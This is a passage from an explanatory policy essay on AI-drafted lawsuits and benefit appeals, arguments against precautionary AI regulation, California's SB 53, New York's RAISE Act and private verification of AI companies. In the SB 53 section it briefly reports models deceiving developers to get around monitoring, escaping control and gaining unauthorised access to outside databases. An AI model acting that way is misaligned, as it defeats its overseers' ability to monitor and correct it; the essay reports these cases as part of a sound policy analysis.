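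Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The federal government had also stopped bringing many cases for the public. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, which left people to sue for themselves.

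Debt is a poor explanation because it would have led to more defendants without lawyers, and their number fell. The retreat from enforcement may well explain some of the jump in 2025, but it cannot explain 2024, when the self-represented share rose from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent under the previous administration. AI is probably the main cause, but nobody has measured how much of the rise it explains.

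The Georgetown response also expresses distrust of AI detectors. Shah and Levy ran one on 1,600 complaints and found AI text in 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, which suggests that false positives are rare in legal prose, but it could still miss a good deal of AI text.

Estimates of AI drafting also depend heavily on the detector's settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, where AI had certainly been used. By this stricter measure, signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they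 examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection. These results show how many people draft with AI, but not how many lawsuits AI has added, since some of those people would have sued anyway.

### Benefit appeals and information requests

Germany's social courts hear disputes over welfare, pensions and health insurance. At the court in Duisburg, urgent applications rose 53 per cent, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The court's president thinks AI was largely responsible, especially in the second half of the year. The court suspects AI because its judges had been receiving extremely long submissions, many from people without lawyers, that relied on invented laws and rulings.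 Those submissions are better evidence of AI use than the rise in applications, which could mislead on its own.

Urgent applications are only a tenth of the court's work, however. The total number of new cases rose by 13.4 per cent to 10,850, still well below the 13,343 of 2016. The average length of a lawsuit fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. The backlog grew by 4.4 per cent, but the court also had about 6 per cent less judges' working time than the year before.

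Figures for North Rhine-Westphalia as a whole are even less striking. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) records 66,308 new lawsuits in the state's social courts in 2025, up 9.3 per cent from 60,671. In 2018, before ChatGPT, they had risen by 15 per cent to 89,384. The increase was sharper in Berlin, where the Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026) counted 23,265 new cases at the city's social court, 15.6 per cent more than in 2024 and the most in six years, although filings there had been growing for some time. Saxony's higher social court, the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht, received noticeably more cases in 2025 but reduced its backlog.

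In Britain, freedom of information requests to central government have reached record highs, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Public bodies told the regulator that AI was making requests more numerous and more complex, and that some requests misquoted the law, according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one of many causes of the increase, partly because a chatbot may suggest a request and offer to write it when someone asks about a problem with the state. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies that investigate complaints from the public. These bodies were receiving more cases, but none seemed to have formally studied AI's role.

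The widest survey, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), covers 2,288 government services in twelve countries. (This is Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, not Samuel Hammond.) It identifies 84 cases where a change in demand fitted a plausible use of AI and where officials (in 58 cases) or another credible source had blamed AI for it. In 87 per cent of the 84 cases, people were using language models to write text with little effort and doing the rest of the process by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated more often than they increased in number, and some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages.

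Schmitz and colleagues call the effects so far moderate and find no severe risk to governments' operations. Their method cannot show how common the problem is, because it misses any surge that nobody has publicly blamed on AI and may include some that officials wrongly blamed on it. They cite a press report of a 55 per cent rise in caseload at some German social courts. That number may not reflect the whole caseload, since Duisburg's own figures show a rise of that size only for urgent applications.

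### How governments have coped

Some courts have begun to stop people from filing their own papers. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing any more papers himself in his case, after he had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that a month earlier Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal had warned litigants that courts have limited time for such material.

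Governments can also make requests more expensive or harder to submit. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. During a consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by IP address and rejected others in batches. Schmitz and colleagues think governments can introduce measures like these quickly and that they will stop most surges, as they have in the past. Such measures restore some of the barriers that used to limit demands on an agency's time. They also fall hardest on poor people and those who are less comfortable online, many of whom had only recently become able to apply with AI's help. A fee does little to deter a single application that runs to thousands of pages.

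Institutions are also using AI. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments answered the surge with AI tools of their own, mostly for one step, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. California Courts Newsroom's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026) reports that most of the state's 58 superior courts have approved some use of generative AI. But Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that of 51 courts that answered a records request, only about a dozen said they were using AI tools.

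An experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles suggests how much the tools could help. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, but someone should first check the creditor's papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments. In 4 per cent, defects in the papers should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. An AI assistant that cited its sources cut reviewers' errors by up to 62 per cent and their time by up to 34 per cent on the checks that required the most searching. The audit also complicates Hammond's story, because it describes a court that was already too busy to check its cases properly, so some of the strain people now blame on AI was there before.

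### Private courts and tax revenue

Only the first part of the obsolescence argument has much support so far. AI very probably brings institutions more work by making drafting easier, and this has happened years before Hammond expected. The courts and agencies in these studies still function, and there is little sign that AI has made any of them unnecessary.

Hammond then predicts that overloaded courts will lose cases to private arbitration. The federal studies cannot test this because they count only filed lawsuits, not disputes that went elsewhere. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* describes an AI tool that the National Center for State Courts and the American Arbitration Association are offering nationwide to help courts settle disputes without a full case. The National Center is the courts' own support body and is helping to move this work out of them,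 so the tool looks more like a way to manage demand than a competitor to the courts. Even a rise in arbitration would not confirm his prediction unless someone could show that the same disputes would otherwise have gone to court.

Hammond expects tax revenue to fall in the early 2030s as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs more complicated, until the tax authority can audit very few returns. Schmitz and colleagues also think tax systems are exposed, because many people who are owed a small refund never claim it, and AI could do the paperwork for them. Revenue also falls in recessions and after tax cuts, so a drop alone would be weak evidence for Hammond's forecast. A better test would be whether tax authorities audit a shrinking share of complicated returns as those returns become more common.

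## The case against precautionary regulation

The governments that would have to write and enforce AI rules also run the courts and agencies that AI has begun to strain. Ball and Hammond both want those governments to hold back from most new AI rules, at least for now. Their several reasons rest on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### What officials do not know

When Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, American law had no safety or security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, and no requirement to test or explain AI systems engineered by other AI systems. Ball thinks these gaps matter, but he opposes filling them because he doubts that officials know enough to design any such standard well, and he thinks that trying would probably make safety and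 security worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are technically possible and which are worth having. For now he would rather trust the laboratories, though not blindly, and he hopes that outside experts will soon check their claims.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, published in December 2025, Ball gave an example of what officials would have to guess. Models that year could not learn lasting new skills while they worked. Developers might solve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, which would change the problem of oversight very little. Or they might let the model keep changing its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which would make tests before release much less useful for predicting its behavior a month later. Ball did not want to write laws for either approach before knowing which one developers would use.

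Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats. A large quantum computer would break much of today's encryption, so the government has already adopted standards for encryption that could withstand one. He thinks defences against biological and cyber attacks deserve similar early work. He objects to rules for AI systems as a whole. For those, he thinks 60 or 70 per cent confidence in a forecast might justify a bet in the financial markets, but not a policy that affects many other people.

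Laboratories probably know more than officials, but that justifies trusting them only if they also have good reason to act on what they know. Ball himself has argued that the threat of lawsuits is too weak a deterrent for the worst risks. His argument that laboratories know more is a good reason to let their engineers draft the technical standards, but a much weaker reason to let the companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

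### Definitions that go out of date

Hammond warns against writing a comprehensive statute at a technological turning point, because its definitions may stop making sense long before lawmakers amend it.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from two legal scholars who want governments to do more than Hammond's warning might suggest. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026; Charlie Bullock, not Hammond's coauthor Justin Bullock) cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also describe how quickly SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, would have aged. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training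 run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Hammond's $100 million threshold has the same weakness. He meant it to be temporary, but a number in a statute stays until lawmakers change it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition as needed. Hammond might accept that, since he wrote in 2024 that officials need more discretion when events move fast. But voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, and recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much power Congress can delegate.

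### Rules that are hard to undo

Ball uses open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, as an example of how an early rule could lock in a bad path. If many people can build and run strong models, a few giant companies may find it harder to dominate, and a badly designed safety law could destroy that protection. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea, but he objects to settling the question before anyone knows the answer.

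In the interview, Ball also agreed that an office set up to prevent AI catastrophes would attract groups with other aims, such as teachers, actors and therapists who want to protect their jobs. He accepts that society may decide to protect some of those jobs, but he wants it to do so deliberately. An agency occupied with such fights would also have less time for catastrophic risk.

Wiblin argued instead that governments could adopt rules early, see how they work and improve them each year, as technology companies do with their products. He also doubted that a moment of clarity would ever come, because the technology keeps changing. Ball replied that American government is reactive by nature and that there are good reasons to want it that way. This is a fair description of Congress, but a government that reacts slowly needs more warning, which makes waiting riskier.

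### Targeted rules and wide deregulation

Hammond favors targeted regulation and wide deregulation because he thinks older laws, written with other technologies in mind, are the main legal barriers to using AI. He added in his 2024 theses that lawmakers expect imperfect enforcement. If AI makes violations easy to detect, the same laws become much stricter without anyone voting for the change, as a speed limit would if cameras caught every driver who exceeded it by one mile an hour.

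Many free-market writers say that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hammond thinks this approach is less restrained than it sounds, because a law about uses can reach every bank, school, hospital and employer that runs the software, while a law about the most powerful models can be limited to a handful of companies. He cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of how widely rules on uses can apply.

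Ball's examples of harmful old rules mostly concern jobs that the law reserves for people. Workplace safety rules require a human inspector in places where a drone or a walking robot could do the work for much less. Nevada and Illinois have barred chatbots from providing mental health services, which Ball calls interest-group politics. Neither Ball nor Hammond has measured whether such rules do more harm than new AI rules would prevent. A legislature could also relax these rules and still regulate AI, for example by letting drones inspect bridges while requiring licenses for frontier models.

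### A diagnostic app under both regimes

Suppose a start-up uses a frontier model to build an app that examines photographs of moles and tells people whether they might have melanoma. Under American law, software that diagnoses disease from medical images is a medical device, so the start-up has to show the Food and Drug Administration evidence that the app works and get permission to sell it. The agency can approve some later changes in advance, but replacing the underlying model may require a new review. If each review takes six months and a better model comes out every three, the app will always be about two models behind.

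State licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis for clinicians, so a doctor would probably have to approve each result. Reviewing a million photographs at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 doctors. Privacy law usually requires a clinic to get the patient's permission or remove identifying details before the start-up can reuse a photograph to improve its product. A state law against algorithmic discrimination might also require the start-up to assess whether the app works equally well for different groups.

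Under Hammond's formula, the company that built the frontier model would test it for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government. The start-up would not have to do either, and broad deregulation would presumably remove the requirement for a doctor's signature and speed up the device review. The app would become much cheaper, and people who live far from a dermatologist could use it.

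But the app might miss melanomas on dark skin. Testing whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon would not reveal that, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear might not find out for years, so somebody still has to check the app's accuracy. The doctor's signature is easier to give up, because a doctor who clears 160 photographs in an eight-hour day may add little to an app that has already passed a good trial. The example therefore supports repealing rules that require a person to do the work, but it gives little reason to repeal rules that require evidence of accuracy. Ball may agree, since he told Wiblin that society should want medical AI to be safer than human doctors, and someone would have to measure whether it was.

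### SB 1047 and Colorado's discrimination law

Ball began writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text came out. In his first article, he accused California of trying to strangle AI. The original bill would have created a body to oversee frontier developers, and he considered such a body very dangerous. He also thought the bill's liability rules were premature and disliked its use of computing power to decide which models to cover. After late amendments, he was only moderately opposed. By then he could see a plausible case for the bill, but he was less sure than its supporters about what exactly the catastrophic risks were.

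About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning model that helped change Ball's mind. He concluded from it that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. His later support for SB 53 is consistent with his argument, because he thinks the right time for a rule depends on how clearly people can see the risk.

He also said that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about a bill aimed at rare events. Even if the chance of a catastrophe without the bill had been 5 per cent a year, the year would probably have passed without one.

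Hammond's 2024 theses contain arguments for and against SB 1047. The bill covered roughly the narrow group of developers he wanted overseen. But he also advised states to modernise their offices and avoid a patchwork of incompatible safety rules, which counts against any single state's safety law.

Colorado passed SB 205 in 2024 to make companies guard against bias when they use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. It is the kind of use-based law that Hammond warns against, and Ball called it "very stupid". He said Colorado had modelled parts of it on the EU's AI Act and had run into the same trouble. Lawmakers told companies to do a good job, but when the companies asked what that meant, officials did not know. Colorado then kept postponing the law.

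Those delays support Ball's claim that legislators did not understand what they were asking for. They also count against his claim that early rules are hard to undo, because Colorado postponed this one fairly easily. His argument from ignorance is weaker here than it is for superintelligence, which nobody has dealt with before. Courts have handled discrimination in hiring and lending for decades, even if it is harder to detect in software.

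### Preemption since 2025

Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws in June 2025, when they put a moratorium into a budget bill. According to Winter and Bullock, it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. A later version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles.

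Ball cares about preemption mainly because it could stop states from protecting occupations from AI. He cares much less about removing frontier safety laws such as SB 53. The moratorium would have done only part of what he wanted. It might have blocked the Illinois law on chatbot therapy, but the final version exempted "generally applicable" laws, so the medical licensing rules in the melanoma example would probably have stayed in force. This fits Hammond's complaint that the moratorium's supporters had misjudged which laws would slow AI down.

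Winter and Bullock use Ball's own worry about lock-in to argue against broad preemption. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If it overrode state laws without adopting federal rules, it would probably take years to reverse that decision or fill the gap. They propose that Congress first decide on a federal policy and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. That policy could be deregulation, as it was for airlines in 1978.

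President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025. After preemption failed in Congress again (Transformer, *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*), he issued an executive order in December. In a draft described in Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), the White House planned to put conditions on federal grants and create a task force to challenge state laws in court, both weaker tools than a statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact its proposed framework by the end of the year, according to Proskauer.

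Two federal drafts followed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act for discussion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill combines transparency duties, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification with a three-year limit on state laws. Much of this matches what Ball supports, and the time limit reduces the danger of lock-in.

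The Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would go much further. It would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

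As of early December 2026, there is no general federal override of state AI laws, so states can keep passing and enforcing them unless a court stops them. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist, although a federal standard could follow. If the Senate draft is a guide, supporters of preemption may have to accept a federal power to block models in return. Ball and Hammond have argued against early, prescriptive rules of this kind.

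### Uncertainty and irreversible harm

If nobody knows how to write a good safety standard, nobody can be confident that a model is safe because it passed the developer's own tests. Ball treats this ignorance as a reason to leave developers free, but a supporter of precaution could treat it as a reason to make them wait. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove their case, and history does not settle that. Winter and Bullock start from the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run, which favours Ball's side, but Ball's own example of farming favours precaution.

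A simple calculation helps separate the arguments. An early rule is worth having if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a disaster comes before governments know enough to write a good rule, *H* is the damage it would do, *r* is the share of that damage the early rule would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the early rule, including the risk of lock-in. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage, and the rule would prevent a fifth of it, the expected benefit is $100 billion.

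Irreversible harm, such as human extinction, makes *H* so large that it can outweigh the drawbacks of lock-in even if the chance of disaster is small. But a large *H* does not answer Ball's argument from ignorance. He thinks a badly designed standard could make AI less safe, in which case *r* is negative and a larger *H* makes the early rule look even worse. To answer him, supporters of precaution need rules that are unlikely to backfire. Ball already accepts some, including disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

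### Preparing to regulate

In their April 2026 essay "Radical Optionality", Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate AI well now but put off most of the regulation itself. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. Ball and Hammond accept most of this. Winter and Bullock add that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

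Their programme includes reports to the government on frontier models, independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers, stronger security at AI companies and higher pay for technical staff. They would also permanently establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models. Its British counterpart gets about ten times the funding. The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers, and Winter and Bullock think almost any amount would be worth spending, given what is at stake. The burden on companies could be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

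This is a strong reply to the argument from ignorance, since officials are ignorant partly because they lack staff and information. It also points to a problem with Ball's timing. In his February essay, he took seriously the possibility of AI reaching something like superintelligence within a few months to two years after automated research began in earnest. If that happened, a government that had waited for clear evidence before hiring experts would have almost no time to use them.

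Neither Ball nor Hammond appears to have answered the essay directly, and the two sides do not disagree much. Bullock (2026) later described radical optionality as compatible with other proposals for governing AI, including Ball's. Ball would probably object most to building a large office inside the government. In February he wrote that governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy and use technology, so private organisations should do the checking. He also fears that interest groups would take over a public regulator.

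Winter and Bullock discuss a similar danger, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of their measures would not let an agency forbid anything, and that Congress and the White House can supervise it. The limit on powers is reassuring, but political supervision does little to address Ball's worry, because a teachers' union that wanted to redirect an AI agency would start by lobbying Congress. Private verification does not remove the problem either, because in Ball's own design the government charters and sometimes audits the verifiers, so it would need staff who could tell a good verifier from a bad one.

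## Transparency duties and private verification of AI companies

Ball and Hammond doubt that officials know enough to choose safeguards for AI companies, but both accept laws that make companies disclose which safeguards they use. Officials can require this disclosure without knowing which safeguard is best. A transparency duty leaves the engineering to developers, so it does not go out of date when they find a better method. It also gives the government some of the knowledge it lacks.

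Free-market writers outside FAI have reached a similar view. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench bad policy, and late ones may leave society exposed. Disclosure eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. The report expects those decisions to include stronger rules and says that California's law should not be the final step. People who eventually want strict regulation can therefore support the same law as people who hope it will never be needed.

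### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its transparency provisions were in force by February 2026. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

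A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not specify which tests the company must run or how good its safeguards must be. The company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

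The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

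When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of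 catastrophe.

These definitions leave out some events that a government would probably want to know about. Ziosi and coauthors mention that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and the model had not deceived anyone at the company. The Carnegie authors say California still needs better information about serious incidents.

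Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and SB 53 covers this period too. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that the law's references to internal use and loss of control point vaguely to the risks of automated AI research. The public cannot read these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the details aggregated and anonymized.

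A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

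### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 its duties do not yet bind anyone.

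The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. It differs mainly in its deadlines, its penalties and the office in charge.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | By February 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
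| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
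| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |

Large developers must also file a statement with the New York office every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's running costs. A company that has not filed and paid may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than to licensing, since the company does not have to show that its model is safe.

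The New York office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider asking for more reports. Someone with Ball's worries might see this as the way a modest law grows, but the text mentions reporting and publication and gives the office no express power to choose a company's safeguards.

### Choosing which companies to cover

In his 2024 theses, Hammond argued that safety tests and disclosures for training runs costing more than $100 million are no real barrier to entry, because they cost little compared with the computing power. If they cost $2 million, they would add 2 per cent to the cost of the cheapest run the rule covered, and a company that can raise $100 million for one training run can probably raise another $2 million. The argument works for disclosure but not for a rule that delayed each release by a year, because delay could cost a new company far more than paperwork.

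Hammond's threshold is set in money and SB 53's in computing operations, but both rules cover models based on the size of the training run. Ball, who expects computing thresholds to work less well over time, told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to keep the threshold out of SB 53. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, as DeepSeek's cheap training run suggested, or computing may become so cheap that ordinary models exceed the threshold.

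As a partial remedy, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. But only the legislature can make the changes. Lawmakers chose this arrangement on purpose. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's official analysis, *SB 53*.

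Ball's alternative, a threshold based on research spending, is a form of entity-based regulation, which covers companies instead of models. Many of the relevant risks come from a company as a whole. Its computer security, supervision of staff and use of unreleased models affect everything it builds and do not depend on whether one training run passed a particular number of operations.

A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing would have no revenue, so it would not be a large developer under SB 53. It would not have to publish a framework or send the state summaries about internal use. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the state would receive little other information from one of the world's best-funded laboratories. A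 threshold of, say, $1 billion in annual AI research spending would cover it.

A threshold based on research spending also has problems. A firm such as Amazon does many kinds of research, so officials would need to define which of it concerns AI, and accountants would find ways to classify AI spending as something else. An unusually efficient developer would also fall below the threshold, just as it would fall below a computing threshold. A law could cover any company that met either the spending or the computing threshold, though this would add some complexity.

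OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such requirements would apply to models that can do dangerous things, however much they cost to build. This comes closest to the real concern, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. A developer would therefore have to run good tests to learn whether the law required any, and careless developers would be the least likely to do so.

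### Company accounts without an auditor

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act assigns anyone to check that a developer follows its framework. In the February essay, Ball accepts that this is a serious weakness. He compares it to a law requiring public companies to publish their accounts in a world with no auditors. Walmart could comply by announcing its income, but investors could not tell whether the figure was true.

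Investors trust Walmart's accounts mostly because a private firm has audited them. The auditor checks them against accounting principles written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the system. Ball likes this arrangement because the government does not have to inspect every company's books itself. He thinks AI developers need a similar source of trust, though he would not copy the arrangement exactly.

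His example of what happens without one is the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI said had helped to build itself. It was OpenAI's first release after SB 53's transparency provisions took effect. OpenAI had voluntarily published its safety policy for more than two years, but the company now had a legal duty to follow it. Within 24 hours of the release, The Midas Project, an AI safety organisation, alleged on X that OpenAI had broken the law and could owe millions of dollars. The law allows at most $1 million per violation, so a fine that large would require several.

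Ball declined to say who was right, because he was advising an organisation drafting a report on how to implement SB 53. (The Carnegie report lists him as an adviser.) He argued that safety policies for such a new technology are bound to contain ambiguities, and that no generally trusted party could settle what OpenAI's policy required, so people argued about it online.

A verifier with access to OpenAI's records could have established what the company did before the release, but it would have had more trouble deciding what an ambiguous promise meant. Walmart's auditor applies accounting rules that Walmart did not write, whereas an AI verifier under SB 53 would apply a framework written by the company it was checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nothing in the law stops a company from announcing that it does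 almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. An audit would find that such a company had followed its framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, preferred the original RAISE bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act contains neither rule. Ball regards the lack of fixed standards as partly a strength, because nobody yet knows the best ones. He hopes verifiers will help the industry write technical standards as they learn what works. Those standards would eventually give verifiers something independent to check against. Until then, his comparison with accounting supports checks on honesty much better than checks on safety.

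### The verifiers Ball proposes

Ball wants private, expert bodies whose first task is to check whether developers live up to their public claims about safety and security. They would report partly in public and partly in private. They could also write reports for the government on how automated AI research affects jobs, competition and national security, since they would be the first to see the effects inside AI companies. He wants federal agencies to oversee them because these questions concern the whole country. The idea builds on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of private governance.

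The developer would normally hire and pay the verifier, as a public company does its auditor. This would not need a new law, since an insurer could make passing verification a condition of covering some of a developer's legal liability. A developer that failed would have to fix the problem, find another insurer or carry the risk itself.

Insurance gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to want an honest answer, because the insurer pays if a careless developer causes damage that the policy covers. That reason gets weaker for the largest disasters. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount on a $2 billion accident as on a $5 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to take extra care over the second. Insurance also depends on liability. If the law rarely holds developers responsible for what people do with their models, they have little need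 for insurance and can avoid the verifier that comes with it.

Ball disclosed in the essay that he was affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, and was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He also disclosed that he advised the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and owned a small share of it. The shareholding gave him a reason to want a larger insurance market. A few months after the essay, he joined OpenAI, one of the companies that verifiers would check, which might gain from easy verification.

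### States build the first pieces

Early drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, which would have begun in 2030 under SB 53. Lawmakers removed the requirement from both bills, even though California's own expert group had recommended third-party assessment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. Ball thinks this was probably for the best, because the drafts did not settle who would do the audits, what qualifications the auditors would need, who would assess them or how they would stay financially independent. In February he expected the right time for independent verification to come within a year or two.

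In April 2026, Virginia enacted a framework for independent verification organisations, with standards meant to prevent injury and property damage, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring annual outside audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

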